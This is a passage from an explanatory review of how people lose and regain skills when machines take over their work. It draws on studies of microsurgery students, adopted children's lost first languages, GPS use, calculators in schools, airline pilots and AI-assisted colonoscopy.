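*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* (Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues, November 2026) measured both the loss of skill and the start of its recovery in 25 medical students in Helsinki and Prague. The students were called back a year after an eight-hour course in sewing under magnification, and none had spent more than an hour on such work since. For the test, they had to close a slit in a silicone tube six millimetres wide with twelve stitches.

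The course had cut the median student's time by 25.6 minutes. A year later the median student had lost 6.1 of those minutes and so kept about 76 percent of the gain, well above Tatel's average of 52 percent for speed. The students had also kept an estimated 68 percent of their reduction in errors and 60 percent of their gain in quality, which a rater judged from video on a scale from 4 to 12. These last two estimates are rough, and the plausible range for the error figure is 25 to 92 percent.

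After a break of about five minutes, the students repeated the test and were as fast as they had been at the end of the course. Their only practice since the course was the first attempt, which took the median student 34 minutes, about 93 percent less time than the eight-hour course. But their quality score was still a point lower than at the end of the course. They also made a median of five more errors, though with so few students that difference could be due to chance.

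These students regained their old speed but not their old quality. Nobody knows how much longer they would have needed to regain that too, because the researchers stopped after the second attempt.

The students may also have forgotten less than the first attempt suggests. They had warmed up with six stitches before the tests in the original study but got no warm-up a year later, so Schildt and colleagues think the second attempt may better measure how much skill they had lost. A surgeon can warm up the day before a scheduled operation, but a medic who has to open an airway gets no practice run, and recovering the skill on the second attempt is too late for the patient.

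The study is also limited because the students were beginners who learned one fairly easy task, and a single rater did all the scoring. Over the year, students who had learned from videos alone slowed down by 9.1 minutes, compared with 3.9 minutes for those who had a tutor. This difference could matter a great deal if software replaces human teachers, but the groups were small, and all five students who didn't return for the follow-up had learned from videos.

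### Lost first languages

A forgotten first language seems like a good candidate for a skill that can't be recovered. Children learn the sounds of a language during a sensitive period, when experience shapes an ability more easily than it does later. A child adopted into a family that speaks another language can forget the first one within months.

In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested adults whom French families had adopted from Korea. The adoptees were three to nine years old when they were adopted, according to The Conversation's *When adopted children forget their birth language*, so they must once have spoken Korean well. Their paper, *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults*, reports that the adoptees remembered no Korean and did no better on tests of it than French people who had never been exposed to the language. The adoptees' brains also responded to Korean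 sentences much as the French speakers' brains did.

A later study, *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017), compared 29 Dutch adults adopted from Korea with 29 similar Dutch adults who had never learned Korean. Both groups were trained to tell apart three Korean "t" sounds that Dutch speakers find hard to distinguish, and they were equally bad at it before training. Over 13 sessions in 10 to 12 days, the adoptees improved faster, with the clearest advantage in the first half of the training.

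The two groups looked alike on a single test and differed only once teaching began, like the senior physician and the resident. Pallier's result is therefore compatible with Choi's, since the adoptees in the Netherlands would also have appeared to have lost everything if the researchers had stopped after the first test.

Choi and colleagues also recorded the participants' pronunciation. After the training, Korean listeners recognised the adoptees' sounds more accurately than those of the other group, including "p" and "k" sounds that the training hadn't covered. This evidence is weaker because speakers varied so much that the difference was not significant when the researchers compared speakers instead of listeners. Adoptees who left Korea before six months of age did as well as those who left after 17 months, when they would already have been talking.

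There is even evidence that knowledge can persist without any retraining. In *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021) recorded the brain activity of young adults whom Swedish families had adopted from China at an average age of 18 months. More than 15 years after adoption, their brains responded more strongly to a change in Chinese tone than to a change between two Swedish vowels, as the brains of native Chinese speakers did. The brains of native Swedes showed no such difference. The word "irreversible" in the title refers to the early learning.

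The savings may amount only to a faster start on the sounds, with the words and grammar still to learn. None of the Swedish adoptees could speak Chinese, and the Dutch adoptees' pronunciation remained far worse than that of native Koreans. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which adoptees who had been learning Korean for about two years were no better at hearing its sounds than their classmates.

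People who miss the sensitive period altogether are worse off, but researchers disagree about why. Pallier (2017) contrasts two explanations. One is that the brain's language circuits gradually and irreversibly lose their flexibility. The other is that the circuits stay flexible, but continued use of the first language prevents people from learning a second one perfectly. Neither explanation obviously applies to diagnosis or programming, which people learn as adults. The findings are more relevant to children who let a machine do their early practice, but speech sounds are a special case, so we can't infer from them whether a child who learns to write late will always write badly.

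### Does age make relearning harder?

The few experiments on age and forgetting don't show that older people lose skills faster or relearn them more slowly. In *Visuomotor adaptation across the lifespan*, people steered a cursor that didn't move in the same direction as their hand. When they met the same distortion a second time, all age groups corrected for it faster than before, and by a similar margin. In *Challenge to promote change*, young and older adults forgot a similar percentage of a movement skill. Both groups forgot less if they had practised its variations in random order instead of one at a time.

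These are simple laboratory tasks, and the breaks were much shorter than the years-long ones that matter at work. The typist who retrained in his eighties is encouraging, but his is a single case. Nobody seems to have tested whether a 60-year-old physician who has left diagnosis to software for ten years would need more retraining than a 40-year-old who has done the same.

### Which skills can people recover?

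People who once learned a physical task properly seem to regain their speed quickly, sometimes within an hour. Accuracy fades faster and, in the microsurgery study, recovered less completely. Skills learned in a short course can disappear entirely. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe nine trainees who learned an operation on a simulator, still had the skill after six months, and had returned to their starting level after 18. Oskar and colleagues describe a study of 107 emergency physicians in which the benefit of a simulation course on resuscitating children had disappeared after four years. Neither result rules out savings, since people who score like beginners may still relearn the skill faster than beginners learn it, as the adoptees did.

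Experts probably keep more skill than novices, but the evidence is thin. In the same simulator study, ten senior consultants performed steadily, but they had kept operating every day. In another study in the surgical review, 16 urologists took a robotic surgery test before and after six weeks away, and the trainees lost more accuracy than the experts. Six weeks is too short to tell us much about an engineer who has left fault-tracing to an agent for two years.

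Oskar and colleagues found 37 studies of how emergency physicians lose procedural skills. Most were small and followed people for a year or less, few included experienced doctors outside teaching hospitals, and in many the loss of skill was a side issue. The review also excluded clinical reasoning and decision-making, the part of a doctor's work that AI is most likely to take over. The guess that the senior physician could regain the skill behind a patient note in a few weeks is consistent with the research on savings, but no study in either medical review followed experts through years without practice and then timed how long they took to regain their skills.

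## What have satellite navigation and calculators done to human ability?

Children have used pocket calculators at school since the 1970s, and satellite navigation, or GPS, became common among drivers in the 2000s. Both tools took over mental work that most people used to do themselves, and both have been around long enough for any lasting harm to show. People who fear that AI will weaken human thinking often cite GPS, while those who find the fear exaggerated tend to cite calculators.

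### Two ways to find a route

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) distinguishes two ways of finding a route unaided. Travellers can learn where landmarks lie in relation to one another to build a mental map, or they can learn a sequence of turns, such as left at the church and right at the petrol station. Mental maps depend on the hippocampus, a brain region also needed to remember events. Turn sequences depend on the caudate nucleus, which is also involved in habits such as riding a bicycle.

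A learned sequence of turns works well until roadworks close a street, when a driver needs a mental map to work out a detour. Following spoken directions is much like following a learned sequence, so Dahmani and Bohbot suspected that people who had followed spoken directions for years would use mental maps less when they had to navigate alone.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

The researchers tested 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 and used detailed questions to estimate each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use. In one test, the drivers stood at the centre of a virtual landscape with twelve paths leading outwards. They saw neighbouring paths in pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to a hidden object. They could remember where the object was, such as a bit to the right of some pyramids, or remember which way to turn, such as left on seeing the pyramids. Both methods worked until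 the researchers paired each path with its other neighbour, so that a path that had been on the left could now be on the right. Drivers with a mental map could still find the objects, but those who followed the rule "go left" took the wrong path. In a second maze, the drivers also explained how they had found the objects and drew a map from memory.

Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on five of the eleven measures, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.26. At a correlation of −0.20, GPS use accounts for about 4 percent of the differences in drivers' scores. The other six measures, including how quickly drivers learned either maze, showed no clear relationship with GPS use.

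About three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers came back, and the researchers compared each driver's GPS use since the first visit with the change in their scores. Some of these correlations were much stronger than the earlier ones, so the figure a later writer quotes depends on which analysis it comes from. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, gives −0.20 to −0.22, from the 50 drivers. The stronger correlation of −0.68 comes from the 13 who returned, and from only one of the eleven measures.

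| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score, 50 drivers | GPS hours since first visit and change in score, 13 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| First try with the new pairs | −0.22 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Second try with the new pairs | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.68 |
| Map drawn from memory | −0.22 | −0.52 |
| Landmarks used | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26 | −0.57 (not significant) |

With so few people, the plausible range for the −0.68 runs from −0.10, almost no relationship, to −0.91, a very strong one. The two analyses also have different results for the new pairs. GPS use went with worse results on the first try but not the second among the 50 drivers, and on the second but not the first among the 13. The results for maps and landmarks are more consistent. If GPS does harm people's navigation, the most likely reason is that heavy users take in less of their surroundings.

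Dahmani and Bohbot doubt that poor navigators simply use GPS more, because drivers with more hours of use didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But these ratings were a poor guide to how well the drivers navigated. In the second maze, the ratings were unrelated to performance. In the first, drivers who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on the second try with the new pairs. A driver whose navigation was getting worse might not have noticed. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from 13 people.

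### Later studies disagree

*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 817 Americans with nearly the same questionnaire about reliance on GPS that the Montreal drivers had answered. They then played a mobile game in which they memorised a map and steered a boat to a series of checkpoints. Earlier research had found that scores in this game predict how well people find their way in real streets. People who relied more on GPS steered routes just as short as everyone else's, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small effect.

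Yavuz and colleagues suggest that the two tests may require different abilities. Their participants saw a map once and then followed it from memory, whereas the Montreal drivers had to learn a place by moving around in it. GPS could weaken the second ability without affecting the first, but nobody has given both tests to the same large group.

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), a review of 23 studies, found that people who used GPS more knew somewhat less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and rated their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). They were no worse at reaching places (0.07, not significant), but eight of the nine experiments behind that figure tested people while they were using the GPS, so those eight did not measure unaided performance.

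All five studies in the review that compared heavier with lighter GPS users found that the heavier users knew less about their surroundings. Of the six experiments in which researchers decided who used GPS, two found that it worsened people's knowledge of their surroundings, two found that it improved that knowledge on at least one measure, and two found no difference. The results could differ between the two kinds of study because people with a poor sense of direction choose to use GPS more, or because the harm takes years to appear and the experiments were short.

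Even a clear result from a short experiment wouldn't show that anyone had lost a skill. Dahmani and Bohbot describe an experiment in which people who had walked a route with GPS drew it less accurately than people who had first walked it with a guide. The GPS users hadn't learned that route, but they might have learned the next one well without the device. The more worrying claim is that GPS makes people worse at learning any new place, and testing that takes years of follow-up. Miola and colleagues found only two studies that followed people over time, the Montreal study and one that lasted three months.

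Age may also matter. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on navigation tests. The researchers suggest that these drivers may have learned to navigate before GPS became common. If so, the main danger is never-skilling among younger drivers. But most of the people in the boat game were in their twenties, and their reliance on GPS made no difference.

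How people use GPS may matter more than how often they use it. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 249 people in total. People who depended more on GPS navigated worse, but many users consulted it to add to what they already knew about an area, not to replace that knowledge.

### Would the skill come back?

Nobody seems to have asked heavy users to give up GPS and then measured whether their navigation improved. Miola and colleagues list no such study, and Yavuz and colleagues call for research that changes people's habits instead of only recording them. So there is no evidence on whether drivers who stopped using GPS would recover any skill they had lost.

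The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could recruit 200 heavy GPS users, ask half to drive without it for three months, and test everyone before and after. A Magdeburg study of ageing had a similar design. *Hippocampal vascularization is associated with greater efficiency* describes how 38 people aged 62 to 84 spent three weeks finding places on a medical campus with a map on their phones, while a control group of 20 walked the same distance without having to navigate.

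For most drivers a slow recovery would matter little, because they can stop and ask the way. It matters more to Inuit travellers in northern Canada, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and stars. The direct route on a GPS screen may cross dangerous ground, and Dahmani and Bohbot note that relying too heavily on the device can be deadly if it breaks down. Someone whose device fails far from home has no time to relearn how to read snow. (The US Navy resumed teaching its officers to navigate by the stars for a similar reason.)

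### London's taxi drivers

The best evidence that navigation changes the brain comes from people who learned to navigate without a device. To get a licence, a London taxi driver must memorise some 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which usually takes three to four years. Maguire and colleagues reported in 2000 that the back of the hippocampus was larger in taxi drivers than in other people, and the front was smaller. According to *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain*, a later review, both differences were greater in drivers who had been in the job longer. Driving alone doesn't explain the differences, because taxi drivers also differed from London bus drivers, who spend as much time at the wheel but follow fixed routes.

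*Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (Woollett and Maguire, 2011) tested whether people with an unusual hippocampus were more likely to become taxi drivers in the first place. The study scanned 79 trainees before they had learned the streets and 59 of them again three to four years later. In the first scans, trainees who later qualified looked no different from those who didn't, or from 31 men outside the trade. By the second scan, the posterior hippocampus had grown in the 39 who qualified, but not in the 20 who failed or gave up, or in the men outside the trade. The successful trainees had studied for about 35 hours a week, twice as long as the others.

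The new drivers had also become worse at reproducing a complicated drawing half an hour after seeing it. They did less well than the men outside the trade, although the two groups had not differed on this task before training. Experienced drivers have the same weakness.

Woollett and Maguire also describe research on retired drivers, whose brain and memory differences both ran in the opposite direction. They take this as a hint that the changes reverse when drivers no longer need their map of London. If so, brain growth from practice doesn't last without it, but the weakness at drawing from memory may fade too. This doesn't show whether a retired driver could regain the map by going back to work, or how long that would take. The trainees were about 38 on average, so the adult brain can at least make such changes well after youth.

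Dahmani and Bohbot tested navigation but scanned nobody's brain in this study, so it doesn't show that GPS shrinks the hippocampus of ordinary drivers. Among people who aren't taxi drivers, hippocampus size may not be related to how well they navigate. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* describes two studies that found no such link, the larger of them with 90 people.

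### Calculators in the classroom

Researchers have studied calculators far more thoroughly than satellite navigation, and usually with control groups. *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004) counted more than 120 studies that compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who didn't.

The first large meta-analysis of research on calculators was a doctoral dissertation, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984), which combined 529 results from 79 research reports. Hembree published the findings with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. When teachers used calculators alongside traditional lessons, the average pupil improved at pencil-and-paper mathematics, both in exercises and in problem solving. The exception was Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

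Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, repeated the analysis with 53 studies and published a version in 2003. Pupils who used calculators kept their skills or improved them. The gains were clearest when pupils could use calculators in the test as well as in lessons, but those gains partly reflect performance with the tool. Tests without calculators matter more for judging dependence, and Ellington found no general harm there either. But Ellington had too little data to tell whether pupils retained their skills or could apply them to new kinds of problem.

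How strictly a school limits calculators may not matter much either. Jones and Tanner (1998) compared the basic skills of three groups of students, 1,545 in all, whose schools restricted or discouraged calculators to different degrees. The groups' average scores were 27.8, 28.4 and 28.0. The largest gap is about 0.04 standard deviations, which is negligible.

A more recent review, for the Education Endowment Foundation and the Nuffield Foundation in England, also covered mental arithmetic. According to Tes, an education magazine, it found that calculators don't generally harm arithmetic and can improve it when teachers use them alongside mental and other methods. Pupils taught this way also tend to use calculators less, and more sensibly. The review advises against daily use in primary school but favours more frequent, unrestricted access in secondary school. This is consistent with Hembree's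 result for Grade 4, since younger children are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator would do for them.

Schools also let some skills go on purpose. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, an American association, predicted that some computational skills would "no longer retain their same importance" once machines were widely available (quoted in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education*, 1981). Few people can now work out a square root by hand. Society was right to let this skill lapse, because almost nobody needs it and anyone who did could learn the method from a book in an afternoon.

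### Calculators were mostly harmless, so will AI be too?

This argument is mostly right about calculators, at least for pupils who kept having ordinary mathematics lessons. Whether it also holds for AI depends on why calculators did so little damage.

This is partly because schools kept teaching arithmetic. Loveless points out that the pupils with calculators in these studies followed the same curriculum as those without. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* notes that ministers banned calculators from the national tests that children take at about age 11, which gives English primary schools a reason to keep teaching arithmetic. The children given calculators in this research still had to practise without them, so it doesn't show what would have happened if schools had handed out calculators and stopped teaching multiplication.

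A calculator also does only part of the work. Suppose someone wants to tile a floor that measures 4.2 by 3.6 metres, and each box of tiles covers 1.5 square metres. She has to know to multiply the first two numbers and divide by the third. The calculator then shows 10.08, and she has to realise that she needs 11 boxes. If she types 42 instead of 4.2, it shows 100.8, and she will notice the mistake only if she has a rough idea of the right answer. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* reported that some educators credited calculators with reviving the teaching of this skill, estimation.

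With a chatbot, she can photograph the room and the label on the box and ask how many boxes to buy. The chatbot will choose the method, do the sums, round up, and probably suggest a spare box for breakages. She practises none of the steps she still had to do herself with a calculator. *Cognitive Debt* draws the same contrast, between calculators that took over arithmetic and language models that take on open-ended reasoning, writing and analysis. The pupils in the calculator studies still chose methods and judged answers, so those studies can't show what happens to people who stop doing so. Experiments on students who use chatbots for mathematics test this more directly.

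The comparison works better when people use AI for a narrow step. Suppose a programmer decides what a program should do, asks an AI model to write one short function, and tests it herself. She is using AI much as the tiler uses a calculator. She may get slower at writing such functions by hand, but she still practises the harder parts of her job. She could also hand the whole project to an AI agent, so how well the comparison holds depends on how she uses AI as well as on what it can do.

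People are also rarely left without a calculator. Calculators are cheap, run for years without a network, and don't all fail on the same day, so an adult who has forgotten long division can nearly always find one that works. AI services can fail together, as they did in September. Calculator errors are also easier to catch than AI errors. They nearly always come from pressing a wrong key, and a rough estimate exposes most of them, whereas a flaw in a chatbot's legal argument may be visible only to someone who could have made the argument herself.

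For adults at work, GPS may be a closer comparison to AI than calculators are. It chooses the route as well as describing it, and no school or employer makes drivers practise without it. An accountant who leaves her reasoning to AI is in a similar position, unless her firm sets aside time for her to work unaided. The research on drivers gives her some reason for concern, but it consists mostly of small correlations, and the largest study found none. The calculator research is stronger, but it followed children who were still being taught, not adults who had stopped doing arithmetic decades earlier, and it didn't measure how quickly such adults could relearn it.

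## Have automation and AI eroded the skills of pilots and clinicians?

Pilots and doctors resemble that accountant more than schoolchildren with calculators do, because they are experts who have handed part of their work to machines. People can die if a pilot or doctor can't manage when a machine fails. Airlines have used autopilots for decades, long enough for lasting harm to show. Doctors have used AI routinely for only a few years, mostly to examine scans and to find growths in the bowel.

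Automation can make experts perform worse. They may stop paying attention because the machine is usually right, or lose the skill through lack of practice. An inattentive pilot can do better as soon as something catches her attention, but one who has lost the skill has to practise first.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described both problems in *Ironies of Automation*. The paper is mainly about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a plant partly because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

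Bainbridge warned that an expert operator who has only watched a plant run for years may have become a beginner again. Experienced operators can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot in one direction and then the other. An operator who has lost this skill can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

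Operators also need to understand the plant well enough to deal with a fault they have never seen. They develop this understanding by acting on the plant and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills, a problem known as never-skilling.

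Watching is difficult too. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some employers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy a number without noticing it.

Even a skilled and attentive operator needs time to find out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The recovery time *R* therefore includes the minutes a person needs to understand the situation, and practising the skill beforehand can't remove all of them.

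She proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, having them practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't prepare them for faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because operators get so little practice from running them.

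This makes the option-value calculation harder. When a machine fails less often, the chance *p* that anyone will need the manual skill falls, which is a reason to let it lapse. But the upkeep *m* rises, because the employer has to pay for practice that frequent failures used to provide. Paying more to maintain a skill that is less likely to be needed makes sense only if a failure would be very harmful.

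### Complacency or lost skill?

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system poorly because it is usually right. A pilot who misses a wrong altitude setting after a thousand uneventful flights may still know how to correct it. Alarms, shorter monitoring shifts or a second person checking might help her, but more flight training probably wouldn't.

Researchers can separate complacency from skill loss by switching the machine off, telling the person it is off, and measuring performance immediately. If performance returns to normal at once, the problem was complacency, but if it recovers only over several sessions, the person had lost some skill. Few studies do this, so many results described as deskilling could be partly or wholly due to complacency.

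Complacency can be deadly, since attention returns only if something prompts it. Complacency can also lead to skill loss, because a pilot who stops following what the autopilot is doing no longer practises the thinking she would need to fly without it.

### Pilots in a simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which a small group of airline pilots flew a Boeing simulator with different amounts of automation. Inside Science describes the steps. With the autopilot off, the pilots moved the controls themselves but still followed the computer's instructions. With the flight director off as well, they lost those instructions and had to work out what to do from their instruments. With everything off, they also had to remember where they were, where they were going and where they should have been. The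 pilots had more serious problems with this last task, which Casner called "flat-out intellectual work".

Their hand skills held up better, and the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, cites tracking the aircraft's position without a map display as one skill that had weakened. The same pattern appeared in 1970s research on pilots, and it fits skill-decay experiments, in which people lose more on mental tasks than on physical ones. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much each one had lost, and some may never have been good at navigating without a map display.

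The researchers concluded that pilots' thinking skills may depend on how actively they follow what the automation is doing. If so, pilots could do some of the practice with almost no extra effort and without touching the controls. For example, a pilot could work out the next heading before looking at the one the computer has chosen, and then compare the two.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that manual skills can suffer too. They had airline pilots hand-fly a landing approach in a simulator, without the flight director, and measured how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, strayed further. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience.

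These two results are compatible because Casner's pilots could control the aircraft acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations that an examiner might let pass. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots in different jobs, so differences other than practice could explain part of the gap. Neither team retrained the weaker pilots to see how quickly they would improve.

### Air France 447

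On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

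The French investigators' final report on the crash of Air France Flight 447, published in 2012, described a longer chain of causes than the common claim that automation had made pilots forget how to fly. The speed sensors failed, the co-pilot made inappropriate control inputs, and the crew neither applied the procedure for unreliable speed readings nor recognised the stall. The aircraft also gave them confusing signals. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept, and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

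The investigators also found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where an aircraft handles differently. In this report's terms, that part of the failure was never-skilling. The investigators couldn't establish whether years of using the autopilot had also weakened skills the pilots once had.

The crash does show how short the time between the first warning and the need for the skill (*T*) can be. Bainbridge had noted that a plant can sometimes be shut down safely while people work out what is wrong, but an aircraft in flight can't. When the autopilot disconnected, the crew had to use whatever skill and understanding they already had.

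### Does flying by hand help?

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage their pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, such as when the workload is low. It warned that pilots who use automatic systems continuously may become less able to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state. Bainbridge similarly suggested some manual work in every shift.

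The evidence that this works is indirect. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that pilots who fly by hand more often do it more accurately, and research on skill decay suggests that even occasional practice helps. But no published study seems to have compared pilots at airlines that followed the advice with pilots at airlines that didn't. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2016 that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it couldn't easily make the comparison either.

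Some kinds of manual flying are also more useful practice than others. A pilot who turns off the autopilot on a clear day but keeps following the flight director mainly practises controlling the aircraft by hand. Casner's results suggest that she would gain more from also turning off the flight director and the map, because the skills those displays replace had faded most. Airlines can arrange this safely in a simulator, though it takes up simulator time.

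### Polish endoscopists and AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors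 had practised for an average of 27.6 years, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of the 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the drop, its introduction led the doctors to find adenomas in about six fewer patients per hundred when they worked without it.

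A lack of practice probably doesn't explain such a drop. These doctors had decades of experience and still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and the number of unaided examinations fell by less than a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI all the time makes doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That is closer to complacency that carries over into unaided work than to a lost skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

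The drop may also have had nothing to do with AI. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, nearly twice as many as in the earlier one. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this increase in workload could have affected the results. But the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than that. The study didn't count screening examinations, and Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking for adenomas, so they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying.

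A different mix of patients could also explain the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they didn't know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

The results with AI fit this explanation. In the later period, doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was also below the 28.4 percent found before AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials comparing AI with unaided work in the same clinics may overstate AI's benefit, because using AI has made the unaided work worse. That could be right, but if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have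 fallen both with AI and without it.

The results also varied widely between clinics. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest declines, including a drop of about 12 percentage points from 39.7 percent at one of them. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, but they find so few that the study could have missed a real difference.

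### What happened when Norwegian clinics took the AI away

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the study, seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

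The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All (13) | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often in the last phase than in the first, and three found them more often.

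Budzyń and colleagues, in Poland, measured doctors' unaided work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues, in Norway, measured it after AI was no longer available. Pedersen's team infers that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital that lost its AI system would have worse detection for a while, but its doctors would regain their skill through their ordinary work.

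A recovery is plausible, but the Norwegian study didn't observe one. The doctors used AI for all their study examinations in the middle phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided detection had fallen by then. Even if it had, the published averages could hide a recovery, because they combine early and later examinations after the AI was removed. Detection in the first 20 examinations would be more informative, but measuring it precisely would require many more doctors.

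The experienced doctors may also have had little lost skill to recover. They gained no measurable benefit from AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to rely on it. Doctors who ignore the boxes on the screen keep searching as before, so the study is less reassuring about doctors who come to depend on a system they find useful.

Its precision is also limited. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, a rise to about 31 percent, or anything in between. These figures make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible.

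The fixed order of the phases is a further weakness, because doctors may have changed for reasons other than AI. The less experienced group did their final-phase examinations an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and the experience they gained in between could have hidden some harm from AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite research that found trainees' detection stops improving after about 300 colonoscopies, which would make this less of a problem. Three of the group's seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and because all three had started with below-average detection rates, the group's average rose. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the group's apparent improvement from 31.9 to 36.3 percent almost disappeared. The group's patients had also changed, which may have affected the results.

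The measure is a substitute for the adenoma detection rate. Doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and the count included growths that weren't adenomas. The count also left out the smallest polyps, which are easiest to miss and which AI is particularly good at finding, so a doctor could have become worse at spotting them without changing the results.

### Three years in Japan

A Japanese study found no decline in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas after AI was introduced. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at one centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. The researchers confirm in *Reply to Henry and East* that the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved in their unaided examinations, and those who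 had started lower showed no significant change. If doctors perform worse only while they are still using AI for other patients, this study should also have found a decline.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, calls that study's findings reassuring but misdescribes the Polish one. It says that Polish detection fell after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors, but the clinics were still using AI and all 19 doctors were experienced. The two studies therefore found conflicting results for doctors in much the same situation, and the timing of the tests can't explain the difference.

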